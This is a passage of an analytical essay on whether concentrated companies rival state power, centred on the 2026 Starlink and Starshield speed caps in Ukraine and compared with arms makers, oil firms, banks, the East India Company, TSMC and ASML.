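In November 2026 the US government tightened its chip export controls, which Chinese companies had been getting around by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule closed part of the overseas market that Nvidia had kept when the government scrapped the Biden rule. The Commerce Department issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has addressed public comments, so Nvidia had less opportunity to change it beforehand.

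None of this sidelined the government, because at each step it either changed its own decision or enforced the existing one. But a company can do better by influencing a decision than by refusing to comply. Anthropic defied a demand and lost its largest government customer, while Nvidia obeyed every licence requirement and got several of them relaxed, at least for a time.

The comparison is not a fair test of the two methods, though. Anthropic wanted to limit what the American military could do, while Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips abroad, which is easier for a president to grant. Nvidia offered the Treasury a share of its sales, while Anthropic's leaders criticised the administration in public. Nvidia is also harder to replace. The Pentagon moved most of its work off Claude in about six months but would need far longer to find another source of comparable chips. Nvidia has not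 openly refused a demand from the American military, so nobody knows whether Hegseth would have given it a three-day deadline.

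## Who controls the switch: Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite links above a certain speed. Nobody admitted to wanting this limit, whereas Anthropic and Nvidia told the US government openly what they wanted. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government decides such limits, but American officials said SpaceX does.

### Two services on one network

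SpaceX runs both services on the same thousands of low-orbit satellites, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026) explains. Starlink is the commercial service, open to anyone who subscribes, and SpaceX sets the conditions of use. Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals by early 2025, many of them from donors such as Poland, and its army uses them mostly for communications and logistics. Musk says Starlink is for civilian or defensive purposes and that Ukraine may not use it for attacks.

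Starshield is the version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. Ukraine gets it through an agreement with the US government and uses it to fly reconnaissance drones and intercept Russian ones, according to *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026). Ukraine also uses it to guide strikes on depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Bloomberg reported in December 2024 that a Pentagon contract would give about 3,000 Ukrainian terminals access to Starshield.

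The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Pentagon has bought some dedicated Starshield satellites but that the service relies on the Starlink constellation as its backbone. Musk's description of Starshield as "owned and controlled by the US government" is therefore only partly true of the hardware. Ukraine controls neither the network nor the contract between the Pentagon and SpaceX. That contract presumably specifies who may order a limit on the service, but SpaceX's engineers can probably impose one whether the contract allows it or not.

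A speed cap limits how fast a terminal can travel and stay connected. It does not affect data speed, so soldiers using a terminal in a trench would not notice it. SpaceX has not explained how it enforces the cap, but the simplest method would use the terminal's own position reports. At 160 km/h a terminal covers about 440 metres in ten seconds, so software could drop the connection if two reports ten seconds apart show that it has gone further. A drone's pilot would then lose the video feed and be unable to steer until the drone slowed down.

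Kyiv had welcomed SpaceX's use of the same kind of control against Russia. Early in 2026, after Russian forces began mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones, SpaceX took steps to block their access, reportedly including a speed limit.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that in 2022 Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink near the Crimean coast, which left Ukrainian sea drones to drift ashore. Musk replied that the service had never been active there. By his account, Ukraine had made an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol so it could attack the Russian fleet there, and he had refused because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without US government approval, and that he would have obeyed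 a presidential order to provide service there.

The corrected version is weaker evidence of corporate power than the original, because SpaceX declined to give Ukraine new coverage and the US government apparently never tried to force it to. But a company executive still decided whether a Ukrainian naval attack would have a working connection, based on his own view of the risk of a wider war.

Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk told a SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were advancing in the south. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, the report said. Ukrainian units lost contact with one another, surveillance drones lost their connection, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November. SpaceX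 called the report inaccurate. If the sources are right, the company switched off a service that soldiers were using in battle, which is much more serious than refusing to extend it.

Starshield was meant to reduce this risk. According to a letter to Musk on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's website (2026), the military wanted Starshield partly because it needed more reliable communications under government control.

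### The limits of autumn 2026

The new limits took effect without warning on the night of 13 to 14 October. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, the limits forced troops to cancel combat missions and complicated logistics and reconnaissance. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps, fighting near Huliaipole in the south, said some drones lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds while flying at only 110 to 120 km/h, long enough to travel 300 to 670 metres with nobody steering. Pilots could slow down to keep the link, but a slow drone is easier to shoot down. Medium-range strike drones need high speed at take-off, and the military warned that unstable connections could prevent some from launching.

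By 15 October terminals were working again at speeds up to 160 km/h (100 mph), but this was a poor compromise for interceptors. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military technology expert who advises the president, said interceptors need Starlink to catch Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones. Even the older propeller-driven Shahed cruises at about 185 km/h, so an interceptor that stays under the limit to keep its connection cannot catch one from behind.

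On 22 October President Trump phoned Musk and asked him to lift the restrictions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Meduza's *Trump called Elon Musk to ask him to lift restrictions* (2026). American and Ukrainian officials said the system began working "more normally" soon afterwards. Two days later Ukraine's presidency said both services were back to their earlier speeds.

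The problems returned in November. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Ravid that limits had caused 10 percent of missions to fail on the first day, 50 percent on the second and 100 percent on the third. On 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky wrote that units along the whole front line and in occupied territory were recording "systematic speed restrictions". Two soldiers told Cook a few days later that the cap was still in place, and Zelensky told Bloomberg the same on 24 November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026).

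The damage from the limits is hard to measure. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the October restrictions, according to the senators' letter, but nobody has shown how many Ukraine would otherwise have stopped. Zelensky blamed the cap for successful strikes on electrical substations. But Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month, twelve times as many as in August, so some would have got through anyway. Andrii Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, said the October changes affected military operations only briefly and harmed civilians more. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War expected the cap to put much more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles.

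### The conflicting accounts

| Date | Source of the account | Who limited the service |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | US officials, speaking to Axios | Not the government, which does not control SpaceX |
| 14–15 October | Musk | The US military "and ultimately" the president |
| 15 October | Three officials, speaking to Reuters | Someone in the White House |
| By 16 October | The White House | Nobody; it was a "technical malfunction" |
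| 16 October | Trump | Not Trump, who did not know who had |
| 16 October | Four sources of *The Telegraph* | Musk proposed it to Trump; one source says Trump agreed |
| 20 October | Sources of *The Wall Street Journal* | Musk, though they disagree on whether he acted alone |
| 20–21 October | Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio | SpaceX could do so under its terms of service, or had the decision to make |
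| November | SpaceX | Nobody; "There has been no change" |

The White House's explanation is the least plausible. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) quotes it as a "technical malfunction". A fault might well cause dropped connections, but it is unlikely to produce a cap of exactly 100 mph. The round number suggests that somebody chose the setting. Someone could still have made an innocent mistake, such as applying a commercial plan's rules to Starshield accounts, but correcting it should have taken only hours once Kyiv complained.

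Reuters' sources said Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed down. When Ukrainian officials phoned the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, they were told that the White House had made the decision. The sources did not say who in the White House had made it. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House did.

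The White House also had a motive, because Trump wanted Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries. He blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated. American officials also threatened to withhold intelligence about Russian missile launches. A cap that made long-range strikes harder is consistent with this pressure, but it also weakened Ukraine's defences against drones, and Washington had less reason to want that.

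Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026) sets out the evidence that Musk was behind the limits. The *Journal*'s sources said his decision caused "confusion inside the Trump administration". As criticism grew, SpaceX representatives contacted the White House to agree on a statement saying the two sides had coordinated. It would have been odd to negotiate this afterwards if SpaceX had only carried out a written order. Some officials said Musk acted unilaterally, while another source said he had first spoken with several senior officials, including Trump.

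Musk accused Kyiv of using civilian Starlink for lethal attacks and said he had closed this "loophole". *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk maintains he restricted only Starlink. Since Starlink and Starshield share satellites, a change meant for one could conceivably have affected the other. That would explain how Musk could admit one restriction and deny the other, but not why officials cited by Reuters described a message to slow Starshield in particular.

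SpaceX's November denial is hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026) reports that the company told Axios there had been no change, and that Ukraine's presidency said the renewed cap applied in occupied parts of the country. If SpaceX had never lifted the cap there, its statement would be literally true but would contradict Kyiv's announcement of 24 October. Zelensky said that SpaceX had also blamed any problems on "some kind of technical issue", and that he did not believe it.

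### One cut-off, three explanations

The same loss of connection could result from a company decision, a government order, or a government order that the company's chief executive had requested.

If Musk decided alone, SpaceX sidelined Ukraine, much as the satellite firm sidelined the cabinet in the hypothetical border valley. It also sidelined Washington only if Washington had already decided that Ukraine should have the full service. The administration was itself pressuring Kyiv at the time, so Musk may have done something that officials had not ordered but did not mind.

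If the White House gave the order, SpaceX acted as an instrument of the government, and the case belongs with SWIFT and the other examples of weaponized interdependence. If Musk asked for the order and Trump agreed, an executive helped make the policy his company carried out, as the merger view predicts. The cut-off would then have depended on both men, because Musk could have chosen not to ask and Trump could have refused.

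This last explanation fits the most reporting. It accounts for the message to the Pentagon reported by Reuters, Musk's approach to Trump reported by *The Telegraph*, and the earlier conversation that one of the *Journal*'s sources described. But an explanation that combines every account will always fit well, and this one relies on anonymous sources who may have wanted to shift the blame. And if Musk only told Trump what was about to happen, rather than asking for permission, and Trump said nothing, the decision was still Musk's.

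Trump's phone call on 22 October does not settle the question either. It is decent evidence that Musk could get the cap lifted quickly, but much weaker evidence about who had imposed it. If the government controlled Starshield in practice, the president could have told the Pentagon to have the cap removed instead of asking Musk. But a president can phrase an order as a request, and Trump called only after the *Journal* had named Musk.

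Written records could separate the explanations, provided someone reads them in order of time.

| Record | Company decision | Government order | Order that Musk sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message proposing a limit | Inside SpaceX | From an official | From Musk to an official |
| Pentagon's contract correspondence before 13 October | No instruction to SpaceX | A dated instruction | A dated instruction, after Musk's approach |
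| SpaceX's log of network changes | An engineer cites Musk or a manager | An engineer cites the government | An engineer cites the government |
| Messages before the October restoration | Officials ask SpaceX to relent | Officials withdraw the instruction | Officials withdraw it, perhaps after talking to Musk |

SpaceX's network log would show who changed the setting and when, but it could look the same whether or not Musk had lobbied for the order. Only his earlier messages and phone records would show whether he had. The contract also matters, because Musk and Hegseth contradict each other about what it allows. If it lets SpaceX limit Starshield under the company's own terms of service, the government bought a military system without securing control over it. If it reserves that decision for the Pentagon, a limit imposed without the Pentagon's instruction would be a breach, and the government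 would have a legal remedy that it has not publicly used.

### What Congress has found out

On 15 October nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026). The inspector general first suggested that they ask the Pentagon's policy office. That office said it was a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, which oversee the SpaceX contract. The inspector general then declined to investigate but said he might reconsider if new information came to light, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). No one involved disputed that the disruptions had happened or said who was responsible.

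Four senators sought records from SpaceX itself in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026), and Senator Richard Blumenthal announced his own inquiry. On 13 November Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, both Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee, sent Musk the letter about Starshield. They asked SpaceX to preserve all records since 1 September that bear on the limits, including contracts, network logs, the names of people who authorised or made changes, internal legal analyses, and messages between Musk, Trump and other officials, even on personal phones. The request covers nearly every record needed to tell the three explanations apart.

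The senators gave SpaceX until 30 November to confirm that it was keeping the records and to answer their questions. No reply had become public by early December. Unlike a committee subpoena, a letter from members of the minority party cannot compel a reply. Threatening SpaceX's funding might work better. Cohen, Hansler and Atwood (2026) report in *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk's SpaceX without answers* that a leading congressional Democrat warned that lawmakers would withhold funding for SpaceX systems unless the administration and Musk disclosed who had ordered the slowdown. The threat is hard to carry out, though, because the United States also depends on those systems.

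On 1 December a senior NATO official said the alliance knew of the disruptions but had not yet worked out who was making the decisions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026). Kyiv had been waiting for answers from the Pentagon and SpaceX since October, according to Raufoglu's *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*. The uncertainty itself harms Ukraine. If Kyiv knew the White House was responsible, it could offer something in return, such as a pause in refinery strikes, and if it knew Musk was responsible, it could try to persuade him or threaten his business. Instead it has to try both approaches without knowing whether either will help.

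### The search for a substitute

Europe began looking seriously for alternatives in early 2025. That February, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. Musk called the report false and in March promised never to disconnect Ukraine.

The nearest substitute is OneWeb, a network of about 650 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. Germany was already paying for OneWeb service in Ukraine. In April 2025 Eutelsat's chief executive at the time, Eva Berneke, told Reuters that fewer than 1,000 terminals there used it and that she hoped to reach between 5,000 and 10,000 fairly soon. Even 10,000 would have been a fifth of the number of Starlink terminals in the country. Berneke also said that Eutelsat could not take over all of Ukraine's traffic.

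OneWeb suits a headquarters or a hospital much better than a drone. Its terminals are larger than Starlink's smallest, and in 2025 they cost up to $10,000, against $589 for a Starlink terminal in Ukraine. A strike drone destroys its terminal on every successful mission, so 100 successful strikes would destroy up to $1 million worth of OneWeb terminals, compared with about $59,000 for Starlink. If Starlink were shut off completely, Ukraine could therefore keep its command posts connected through OneWeb but still lose most of its satellite-guided drones.

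The United States also has some influence over OneWeb. Most of OneWeb's satellites came from a factory in Florida, and after Russia refused in 2022 to launch any more of them, the company turned to SpaceX and others to launch the rest. Washington would find it harder to switch off OneWeb than Starshield, but it could make replacement parts and launches difficult to obtain.

The European Union's own network, IRIS², is further away. In December 2024 the European Commission signed a contract with a group of European satellite operators for about 290 satellites, at a planned cost of €10.6 billion, with full service due around 2030. A smaller programme, GOVSATCOM, began operating in January 2026 and gives governments secure links by sharing capacity on satellites that member states already have. It has far too little capacity to connect thousands of drones.

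Until then Europe may do better by putting pressure on SpaceX. Within a day of the first cut-off, The New Voice of Ukraine's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026) was considering how Kyiv and its partners could put pressure on Musk. SpaceX sells Starlink to households across Europe and needs national licences to use radio frequencies there. Brazil showed in 2024 that such pressure can work. When a judge froze Starlink's bank accounts during the dispute with Musk's platform X, the company at first refused to block X for its customers but gave way within days. Ukraine has more to lose than Brazil did, because its army relies on Starlink to shoot down drones. A European government that threatened SpaceX's licences would have to consider what the company might do to Ukraine's service in return, and the threat would be useless if the White House had ordered the cap.

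Some American politicians want alternatives too. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, urged Congress and the Pentagon to spend heavily on competition in building and launching satellites, according to h.ua's *Сенатори США закликали посилити контроль за SpaceX через обмеження Starlink в Україні* (2026). He also said systems such as Starshield should operate only under US government control. That would protect Washington from Musk's decisions, but Ukraine would remain just as exposed to Washington's.

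## How technology compares with other concentrated industries

Ukraine has trouble replacing Starlink partly because few companies sell a comparable service. But governments relied on a handful of firms for weapons, oil and credit long before satellite internet existed. If those industries were as concentrated as technology and states still controlled them, then concentration alone is not enough to make a company a rival to the state.

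### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share of the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A market with one firm has the maximum score of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 in this example.

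American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000 and a market of six scores 1,667, so the threshold falls between them. Regulators presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for that presumption at 2,500, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, and regulators lowered it in 2023. They chose both thresholds to assess competition, not national security.

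According to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26 percent of the worldwide cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19, Google 16, Oracle and Alibaba 4 each, and SpaceX 3. Three more companies had 2 percent each, and a dozen had about 1. The squares of the shares add up to roughly 1,360, which is about the score of a market with seven equal firms and well below the threshold. The market has become less concentrated over the past year, mainly because Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three. If Microsoft and Google merged their clouds, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608, to about 1,970, and regulators would presume the merger unlawful.

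The low score depends on treating the whole world as one market. The Pentagon cannot put its files on Alibaba's servers, and its joint cloud contract has only four suppliers. If those four divided the work in proportion to their world shares, the index would be about 3,100. The index also describes only the choice open to a buyer who has not yet committed. A ministry whose logistics system already runs on one company's cloud in effect has only one supplier until it can move.

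### Five arms makers and one customer

The number of American prime contractors in aerospace and defence, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to 5 in the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Some weapons have even fewer makers. Thirteen companies made tactical missiles in 1990, but only three did in 2020. In that year two companies built surface warships, and only General Dynamics made tracked combat vehicles. Even if the three missile makers were equal in size, they would score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, far above the cloud companies.

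Few people describe General Dynamics as a rival to the American state, partly because the government encouraged mergers among defence companies and could also block them. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told industry executives over dinner that the budget after the Cold War could not support them all, and their companies began buying one another. The government sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman in 1998 and the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2022, and Lockheed dropped both deals.

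Weapons makers depend on the Pentagon much more than cloud companies do, because it is often the only customer for a weapon. Lockheed gets about three-quarters of its sales from the US government and needs Washington's permission to sell a fighter to anyone else. The Pentagon's joint cloud contract allows it to spend up to $9 billion with four companies over several years, while Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Bremmer's 2021 talk likened national champions to Lockheed in the twentieth century. The comparison may fit Microsoft's willingness to work with Washington, but Microsoft, unlike Lockheed, could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

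Even a contractor with only one customer can have power over that customer. The Department of Defense reports that only 15 to 40 percent of its spending on major weapons and equipment goes through competitive contracts. A weapon's maker often keeps the rights to the technical data that another company would need to repair or upgrade it. Suppose the government pays to develop all of a radar except two components, which the maker funds itself. The government can give other companies the designs for everything except those two parts, so nobody else can bid to maintain the whole radar. Officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights. They can bargain for the missing rights while several companies are still competing for the first contract, but they have much less leverage once they have chosen one.

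Commercial products make this worse, because their makers don't normally hand over detailed designs. Such products have accounted for more than 88 percent of the department's new contract awards since 2011. Part of the technology companies' hold over the Pentagon is therefore a worse form of a problem it already had with traditional weapons. The department concedes, however, that studies have found no strong link between fewer contractors and higher prices for weapons programmes. It worries more about shortages and a loss of innovation.

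Space launch shows how quickly a list of suppliers can go out of date. The department's 2022 report, using data from 2020, still named Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the two American makers of expendable rockets. The two companies had combined their launch businesses in 2006 as United Launch Alliance, which flew nearly all the big national security missions until SpaceX sued for the right to compete. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in 2015. In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 national security missions, which gives a concentration index of about 8,470, and made roughly half of all orbital launches worldwide.

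The Space Force is trying to reduce this concentration by dividing its orders. In April 2025 it planned to give SpaceX 28 of the next 54 demanding launches, United Launch Alliance 19 and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin 7. That would lower the index to about 4,090 if the other two companies' rockets are ready on time. The need for alternatives became obvious a few weeks later, when Trump quarrelled with Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. They might well have decided differently if five other launch companies had been available.

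### Oil wells and tankers

Bremmer exempted oil companies from his argument because they operate on some government's territory. Iran's experience in 1951 shows why territory alone does not give a government control over them. Seven companies, five of them American, then dominated the world's oil trade. When Iran nationalised the British one, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, it gained the wells and one of the world's largest refineries. But the other big companies would not handle the oil, Britain threatened buyers with lawsuits, and British forces forced a tanker carrying Iranian oil into Aden. Iran's exports nearly stopped, and the companies replaced the lost oil by pumping more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. In 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and the next year a group of Western companies took over running the industry.

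Iran controlled everything within its own borders and still lost, because the companies controlled the ships and access to customers and had the support of two powerful home states.

The seven had held together against Iran, but in 1970 Libya broke the industry's resistance by starting with one vulnerable company. Occidental, a smaller American firm, depended on Libya for nearly all the oil it produced abroad. When the government ordered it to cut production, Occidental asked the company now called Exxon for replacement oil at close to cost, and Exxon refused. That September Occidental agreed to pay Libya more, and the other companies soon followed.

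Over the next decade Iraq, Libya, Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia took over most or all of the production on their territory. By then demand had caught up with supply, so the companies could no longer punish one country by pumping more in another. There were also many more independent buyers. But the governments still needed the companies' engineers. Saudi Arabia finished buying out its American partners in 1980 but kept them on to supply staff and market much of the oil.

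A government that seized an American company's data centre would probably gain less than Saudi Arabia did by taking over its oil industry. An oil well keeps producing for years with competent maintenance, but the hypothetical defence ministry's cloud system locked everyone out after eight hours.

### Banks too important to fail

American banking in 2008 was much less concentrated than cloud computing is now. The three largest banks each held about a tenth of the country's deposits at the end of that year, so the national index was well under 1,000. Yet the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank outside those three, helped set off a worldwide panic. The index measures each bank's share of the business but not how much the banks owe one another.

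How quickly a government can replace a failing bank depends greatly on preparation. On the evening of 25 September 2008, regulators seized Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase. The branches opened as usual the next morning. Regulators had no comparable procedure for Lehman Brothers, which had gone bankrupt ten days earlier. In 2010 Congress created one for large financial groups and made the biggest banks write plans for their own orderly failure. Regulators also required them to hold more capital. No similar law lets the US government take over a failing cloud company overnight and keep its customers' systems running.

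The financial crisis showed that the state could make banks comply, at least when it was giving them money. On 13 October 2008 the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept a total of $125 billion in government capital. The chairman of Wells Fargo objected, but all nine agreed that day. The terms were generous, so this is only a mild test of whether the state can override banks' objections.

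In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money through it. It paid $1.9 billion, and the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because it might damage the economy. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee published internal records showing that some Justice Department lawyers had recommended charges against HSBC, but the department's leaders had declined, partly out of concern for the financial system. This is better evidence for the rival-power view than most of what its supporters cite about technology, because officials wrote down that they were holding back and why.

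Yet the department later found that it could prosecute large banks. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014, and units of Citigroup and JPMorgan did so in 2015. In several of these cases officials first made sure the bank could keep the licences it needed to operate, and no panic followed. Either the earlier fear was exaggerated or the precautions worked. A government that wanted to confront its main cloud supplier could likewise arrange in advance for essential systems to keep running.

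### A company with an army

The English East India Company came closer to being a rival state than any technology company has. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. From 1765 it collected taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

The East India Company also fought wars that Parliament had said it did not want. An act of 1784 declared conquest in India contrary to the nation's honour and policy, and gave ministers a board to direct the company's political decisions. But the board's letters took around six months to reach India. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, fought major wars against Mysore and the Marathas, with encouragement from some ministers. The company's directors complained about the cost, and Wellesley left in 1805, but Britain kept most of the conquests.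 The governor-general in Calcutta had prevailed over both Parliament's stated policy and the company's own head office, so even in this case it is too simple to say that the company held the power.

Parliament regained control of the East India Company mainly by setting conditions when the company needed its help or approval. It first did so after the company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a loan. In 1783 the company helped defeat a bill that would have put commissioners in charge of it, though King George III's opposition probably mattered more, and the next government passed a milder act in 1784. After that, the company needed Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years. Parliament used the renewals to end the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and all its commercial business after 1833. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, 85 years after Parliament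 set its first conditions.

A charter with an end date favours the state because the company loses its rights if nobody acts. A defence ministry's cloud contract usually favours the company. The ministry can let the contract lapse, but its logistics system would stop the same day, so it renews by default.

### The hard case: TSMC and ASML

Advanced chipmaking is more concentrated than any version of the cloud market. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung was second with 5.9 percent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That gives an index of about 5,350, equivalent to a market with fewer than two equal firms. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) uses a broader definition that also covers companies that make their own chips, which lowers TSMC's expected share for 2026 to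 44 percent. TSMC alone would still put the index above 1,800, since 44 squared is 1,936.

TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on its chips. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only manufacturer of these machines, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so the market for them scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

Neither TSMC nor ASML is easy to replace. A customer that wanted to leave TSMC might have to wait years for enough leading-edge capacity elsewhere, because that capacity is in short supply. TSMC does have capable competitors at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both brought out chips made with the latest "2-nanometre" processes before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). ASML is even harder to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV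 machine after years of state-funded work, but it had not yet made a working chip.

Concentration alone does not make a company a rival to the state. ASML's industry is extremely concentrated, yet governments decide where its best machines may go. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government let an export licence for one lapse in 2019, under American pressure. It announced limits on some older machines in 2023 and later extended them. ASML still made a record profit of €9.6 billion in 2025, according to AP's *ASML Makes Record $11.5 Billion Profit, Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs*, and that profit probably made the restrictions easier to accept.

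In 2020 the US government barred chipmakers that use American equipment from supplying Huawei without a licence. The rule applied to TSMC even though its headquarters and most of its factories are outside the United States. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, losing one of its biggest customers and the source of more than a tenth of its revenue.

The current dispute over ASML is mainly between the American and Dutch governments. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to"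 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

ASML has objected too. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors build their own machines faster. The company expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China. But it has not threatened to withhold machines from American customers. Such a threat would be hard to believe, because ASML's own business in San Diego supplies the light source for every EUV machine.

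The TSMC case has limits, because governments can forbid a sale more easily than they can get a company to produce something. Washington could use one rule to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, but it could not order the company to build advanced chip factories in the United States. Instead, it offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and later threatened tariffs on imported chips. The first Arizona factory reached full production more than four years after it was announced. Taiwan's government also depends on American protection, so it has little wish to defy Washington. If China controlled Taiwan, advanced chipmaking would be just as concentrated, but a different state would decide who got TSMC's chips.

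### Is control after the sale new?

Technology companies might differ from other concentrated industries because they keep control over their products after delivery. Sharon Weinberger, a journalist who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) that "nobody has to call the CEO of Lockheed Martin" for permission to use its jets against Iran. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told the magazine that armies had moved from buying equipment to "subscribing to capability", which leaves them dependent on the companies that own it.

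This account fits an American commander using an American jet, but not a foreign air force that flies the F-35, Lockheed's stealth fighter. The aircraft needs regular software updates and data files that help it recognise enemy radars, and American laboratories help prepare those files for most allies. Spare parts come from a shared worldwide pool that the Pentagon owns. Israel has negotiated more independence than other buyers, including the right to install some of its own systems. In March 2025, as Europeans began to worry about this dependence, the Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch". That may well be true, but withholding parts and data would eventually have much the same effect.

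The effect would take time, however. Suppose an air force has 40 flyable F-35s and loses access to parts, and each month 5 percent of the remaining aircraft break down beyond local repair. After t months it has

N(t) = 40 × 0.95ᵗ

flyable aircraft. It would still have about 29 after six months and 22 after a year. A government could fight a short war in that time, or look for another source of parts. A drone over Ukraine that exceeded the Starshield speed limit lost its connection within seconds.

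The F-35 also differs in that the US government would make the decision. It owns the parts pool and controls exports, so an ally has more to fear from Washington than from Lockheed. When Turkey bought Russian air defence missiles in 2019, Washington expelled it from the F-35 programme and refused to let the jets it had ordered leave the United States. For foreign buyers, the F-35 is a good example of the instrument view.

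The United States relies on Lockheed more than Weinberger's remark suggests. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then air force secretary, said the Pentagon had failed to obtain the aircraft's technical data, a serious mistake that gave Lockheed a "perpetual monopoly" on maintaining it. Lockheed could not stop tomorrow's mission, but it has a strong position in every negotiation over the fleet's upkeep.

Like software and satellite companies, firms in other industries have kept control of what they sell. A bank account stays on the bank's books, and the bank can freeze it within minutes. ASML's machines need regular servicing, and the MATCH Act would exploit that need by barring the company from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan.

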